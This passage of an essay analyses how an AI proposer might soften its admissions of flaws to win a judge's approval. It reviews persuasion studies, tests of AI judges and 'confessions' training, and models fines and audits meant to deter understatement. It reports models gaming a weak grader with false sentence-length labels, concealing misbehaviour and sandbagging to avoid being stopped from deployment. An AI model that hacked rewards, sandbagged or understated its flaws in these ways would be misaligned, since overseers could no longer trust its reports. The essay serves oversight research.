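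Banas and Miller (2013) tested a warning about inoculation itself, using *Loose Change*, a film claiming that the US government carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. Participants read a page-long essay meant to protect them against the film and then watched about 40 minutes of it. One version of the essay disputed the film's facts and another disputed its logic. The essay gave less protection to participants who also received the warning.

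*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reports the sizes of these effects. The factual essay alone increased resistance by 1.31 standard deviations, and the logical one by 0.91. For metainoculation, the figure is 0.58 with either essay. This could be the protection that remained after the warning or the amount the warning removed. Either way, the warning removed between about a third and two thirds of the protection.

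This is encouraging for B, but in this experiment the essays were right and the film was wrong, so the warning left people more open to a conspiracy theory. A judge who learns to distrust early admissions could make the same mistake with an honest proposer. As in the drinking-and-driving trial, an accusation of manipulation can also work against a plain admission, and proposers who expect this have less reason to be candid.

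A narrower warning might do less harm. The instructions could tell the judge to compare the size of any admitted flaw with the test results, without suggesting that admissions are suspicious. The rules could also let B accuse A of softening only if B shows where A's words differ from the evidence. Neither change has been tested.

The evidence for metainoculation is also thinner than for inoculation. *Assessing inoculation's effectiveness in motivating resistance to conspiracy propaganda* (Bessarabova, Banas and colleagues, 2024) reused the earlier essay material with 319 American and Finnish students and a 30-minute excerpt from the film. Inoculation worked again in both countries, but the study didn't repeat the warning.

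### Judges who know the tactic

A contest could instead use judges who have seen the tactic many times. *Immunity to the Persuasion Tactic of "Stealing Thunder"* (Dana Weimann-Saks, 2013), published in Hebrew in the journal *Media Frames*, tested 25 retired Israeli judges, who had spent an average of 20 years on the bench, and 103 educated retirees who had never been judges. Both groups read a case adapted from the drinking-and-driving experiments. In one version the defendant volunteered the damaging fact, and in the other the prosecutor revealed it first.

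The other retirees felt much more warmly towards the defendant who volunteered it, rating him 7.00 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.72. The judges' ratings did not differ significantly. Many of those who had read the volunteered version told Weimann-Saks that his admission made him neither more nor less guilty.

She had sent out about 300 questionnaires, and she concedes that the small number of usable replies may explain why she found no effect on judges. For feelings about the defendant, though, 25 people would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one found among the other retirees about nine times in ten, if the judges' ratings varied as much as theirs did. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

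The verdicts are harder to interpret because the article's table and discussion conflict. According to the table, volunteering the fact cut guilty verdicts among the other retirees from 32.4% to 12.9% and raised them among judges from 50% to 78.6%, though the rise could be chance. In the table, judges convicted far more often than the other retirees, but in the discussion the pattern is reversed and attributed to the judges' respect for the presumption of innocence. If the table actually shows acquittals, the discussion is right, but then volunteering the fact made the other retirees convict more often. The verdicts are therefore poor evidence for either the tactic or immunity to it.

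Weimann-Saks suggests that judges resist because they examine a case more carefully, though she didn't test this. If experience itself protects them, officials who approve plans may not get enough of it. A trial judge hears both sides of hundreds of disputes, while an official who approves a control system may never learn whether "occasional" was accurate. Showing officials past plans alongside what later went wrong would give them some of that experience.

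### Instructions to AI judges

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a sentence of advice to an AI judge's instructions helps. The judges saw an image (such as a chart or medical scan), a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was right. They could check each answer against the image.

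Across 14 judges, the share of wrong answers rejected fell from 42.4% to 29.7% when a plain explanation was added to the answer. Rewriting the explanations with 41 persuasion techniques left the share about the same, at 29.9%. A contest rule against manipulative language would therefore probably miss much of the problem, and it would not cover the phrase "an occasional manual restart", which is not manipulative language.

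The researchers then showed ten of the judges persuasive explanations and added one sentence to their instructions.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no added advice | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
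| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Explanations had lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 15.8 percentage points. A sentence advising the judges to be conservative raised the rate by 6.0 points, a relative gain of 25%, and a sentence advising them to answer first raised it by 3.1 points, a relative gain of 13%. Two small Gemma models account for about three quarters of the gain from conservative judging, and the other eight judges improved by only 2 points on average. The warnings about bias and persuasion, the closest of these countermeasures to metainoculation, barely helped.

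The judges also rejected more right answers under the two better instructions. Discernment (*d′*), calculated from the averages in the table, is 0.52 with no advice, 0.55 with the conservative instruction and 0.51 with the instruction to answer first. So the advice mostly made judges stricter, which helps when a judge can reject every plan but not when it has to pick one.

The test of answering first was weak, though, because the judge could already see the explanation and could reply only with a letter, which left little room to work anything out. Hiding the explanation until the judge had committed to an answer might have helped much more.

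It is also uncertain how far these results carry over to stronger judges. The ten judges didn't include Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Luna, the two that rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without on the main set of questions. Every explanation also supported the answer, with no mention of any weakness in it.

### Rewarding honesty separately from approval

A proposer can benefit from softening a disclosure because the same sentence has to inform the judge and win approval. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a way to separate these two purposes during training. After the model answers, researchers ask it for a second report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty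 alone. That score never changes the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions without confessing 4.4% of the time. This seems to be a share of all its answers, so the share of its misbehaviour that it concealed would be higher. If it misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, for example, that share would be 22%.

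In another experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the AI that graded the letter was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader became worse at catching failures. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

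Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this with a calculation in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, it will learn to fool the grader. In the confession, a lie might also succeed half the time, but the truth is easy to write and easy to check, since the model can point to what it did. If the grader confirms honest confessions more than half the time, honesty gets a higher average reward than lying.

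Their follow-up tests came close to measuring softened admissions. A confession counted as complete only if the model said that the bad behaviour had made it fail an instruction. Confessions that mentioned the behaviour only elsewhere, such as among the "uncertainties", went into a separate category. Training made complete confessions more common overall, except in a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately scoring badly. In that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the score that would have stopped its deployment. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline, but admitting an error without giving the reason for it is similar to disclosing a restart without its failure rate.

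If the judge in a contest rejects A's plan because of A's confession, A has a reason to soften the confession, but if the judge never sees it, an unsafe plan may go through. Developers could keep confessions away from the judges whose approvals train the model and show them only to the judges who make real decisions. This would work for a while, but if developers retrain on the real decisions, or customers drop models whose confessions lose them contracts, selection will again favour mild confessions.

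*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two jobs more completely by putting the honest reporter in an added set of weights that stays switched off during the model's main work. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the model behaves the rest of the time, so a safety team can make the reporter as cautious as they like. This separation doesn't change what happens to A's plan once the judge reads the report.

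Rewarding admissions could also produce too many of them. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about each trait. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. If A lists twenty flaws and most are imaginary or trivial, the judge may overlook the controller just as easily as if A had softened that admission. A proposer also can admit only the flaws it knows about. The OpenAI researchers found that most missed confessions came from confusion, and they warned that a confession may leave out whatever nobody thought to ask about.

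### Changing what the judge reads first

The remaining remedies are proposals. One is to have the judge rate B's critique before reading what A wrote about the flaw. For the water plant, this would take four steps:

1. The organisers remove A's remarks about flaws from the plan.
2. The judge reads the rest of the plan, then B's critique and its logs.
3. The judge writes down how often the controller fails and how much that matters.
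4. The judge reads A's account and can revise the rating, but has to give a reason.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Weimann-Saks cites Williams and Dolnik (2001), in which an admission didn't help a defendant if it came after the prosecution had revealed the fact. Likewise, the word "occasional" should have little effect on a judge who has just written "3 in 10". A proposer with a sound answer would probably lose little by waiting, since McGuire found that a refutation worked about as well after an attack as before it.

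The drawback is that B speaks first. If B exaggerates, the judge may anchor on B's figure and then discount A's accurate correction, which is the original problem with the roles reversed. Requiring B to attach its logs would limit this. The organisers would also need to find every mild remark in a long plan, and a capable proposer could scatter such remarks through passages that seem to be about something else.

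A less intrusive remedy is to print the stated flaw and the demonstrated flaw side by side. The judge would see "may need an occasional manual restart" next to "failed in 3 of 10 power cuts", without having to remember either. Unlike an accusation of manipulation, this should not hurt an honest proposer, because the two entries would match if the proposer had fully disclosed the flaw. It would also stop a system that merges similar comments from keeping only the milder one. But it works only if the judge looks at the comparison, and the second column will be empty if no rival has tested the controller.

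### Penalising understatement

The organisers could also fine a proposer that turns out to have understated a flaw. The size of the fine needed can be calculated from the figures in the earlier worked example, if a value of 1 stands for certain approval and approval is proportional to the judge's belief.

After a softened admission, the judge's belief in A's plan is 0.68 if B says nothing and 0.51 if B exposes the flaw. After a full disclosure, we assume it is 0.37 either way, since B has nothing to add. If B is equally likely to expose the flaw or stay silent, the judge's belief after softening averages about 0.60, which is 0.23 higher than after full disclosure. A pays the fine only when B exposes the flaw, which happens half the time, so the fine must exceed twice 0.23, or about 0.46, to make softening worse for A than full disclosure.

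For any chance of exposure *p*, the fine *F* must satisfy

*F* > [0.68(1 − *p*) + 0.51*p* − 0.37] / *p*.

Using unrounded beliefs, this gives the following minimum fines.

| Chance of exposure | Minimum fine |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.95 |
| 25% | 1.08 |
| 50% | 0.46 |
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.15 |

If the only sanction is to reject the plan, A can't lose more than the 0.51 it still had after exposure. Rejection therefore deters softening only if the chance of exposure is above about 46%. When rivals are less likely than that to find the flaw, the sanction has to go beyond rejecting the plan, for example by barring A from later contests. Such a ban would not deter a model that treats each contest as a one-off, as Drexler prefers, unless developers built the loss from the ban into its training.

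A worse difficulty is that A can also say nothing. With an even chance of exposure, silence gives A about 0.53 on average, only 0.06 less than softening. A fine of 0.13 is therefore enough to make A switch from softening to silence. To make full disclosure A's best choice, the organisers would also have to fine A more than 0.33 for hiding a flaw it knew about.

They could instead reward full disclosure. At the same chance of exposure, a reward of more than 0.23 would make full disclosure better for A than softening or silence, without any fines. A wouldn't gain by inventing a flaw as serious as this one, because full disclosure plus the reward comes to about 0.60, and a plan with no known flaw gets 0.70. But A would gain by inventing trivial flaws that hurt it less than the reward helped, so the reward would have to depend on how serious the flaw really was.

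### Who establishes how serious the flaw is

That condition is circular. Penalizing A for understatement, or rewarding it for full disclosure, requires someone to know that the controller fails in 3 of 10 power cuts. A's wording would hardly matter if the judge could find this out reliably, but if nobody can, there is no way to tell a softened disclosure from an accurate one.

The fine is less circular than it seems, because someone other than the judge can impose it, and can do so after the approval decision. Suppose B exposes the flaw 30% of the time. Without any other check, the fine has to exceed 0.87. If auditors also examine one in five of the remaining plans after the decision, and always catch any understatement, a fine of 0.59 is enough. Auditors can spend weeks on a single controller, which the judge can't do for every plan, and they can start with the flaw that a softened admission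 mentions.

Auditors could also compare A's sentence with A's own test records, which is easier than finding the true failure rate and fairer to A. Suppose the controller fails in 10% of power cuts, and A tests it ten times, sees one failure and reports that. If B repeats the ten tests, it will see three or more failures about 7% of the time by chance. A rule that compared A's figure with B's would then penalise an honest proposer. But a rule based only on A's records rewards A for not running tests, so the organisers would have to specify a minimum set of tests.

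Picking plans to audit at random would be safer than picking them by how serious their admitted flaws sound. Weimann-Saks describes studies in which journalists rated a political scandal as less interesting when the politician had revealed it himself, and an analysis of real news stories in which such disclosures led to fewer follow-up articles. In another study, though, people wrote longer articles about a politician who had come forward. If auditors react as most of those journalists did, they will investigate an admitted flaw such as "an occasional manual restart" less often than one that A never mentioned.
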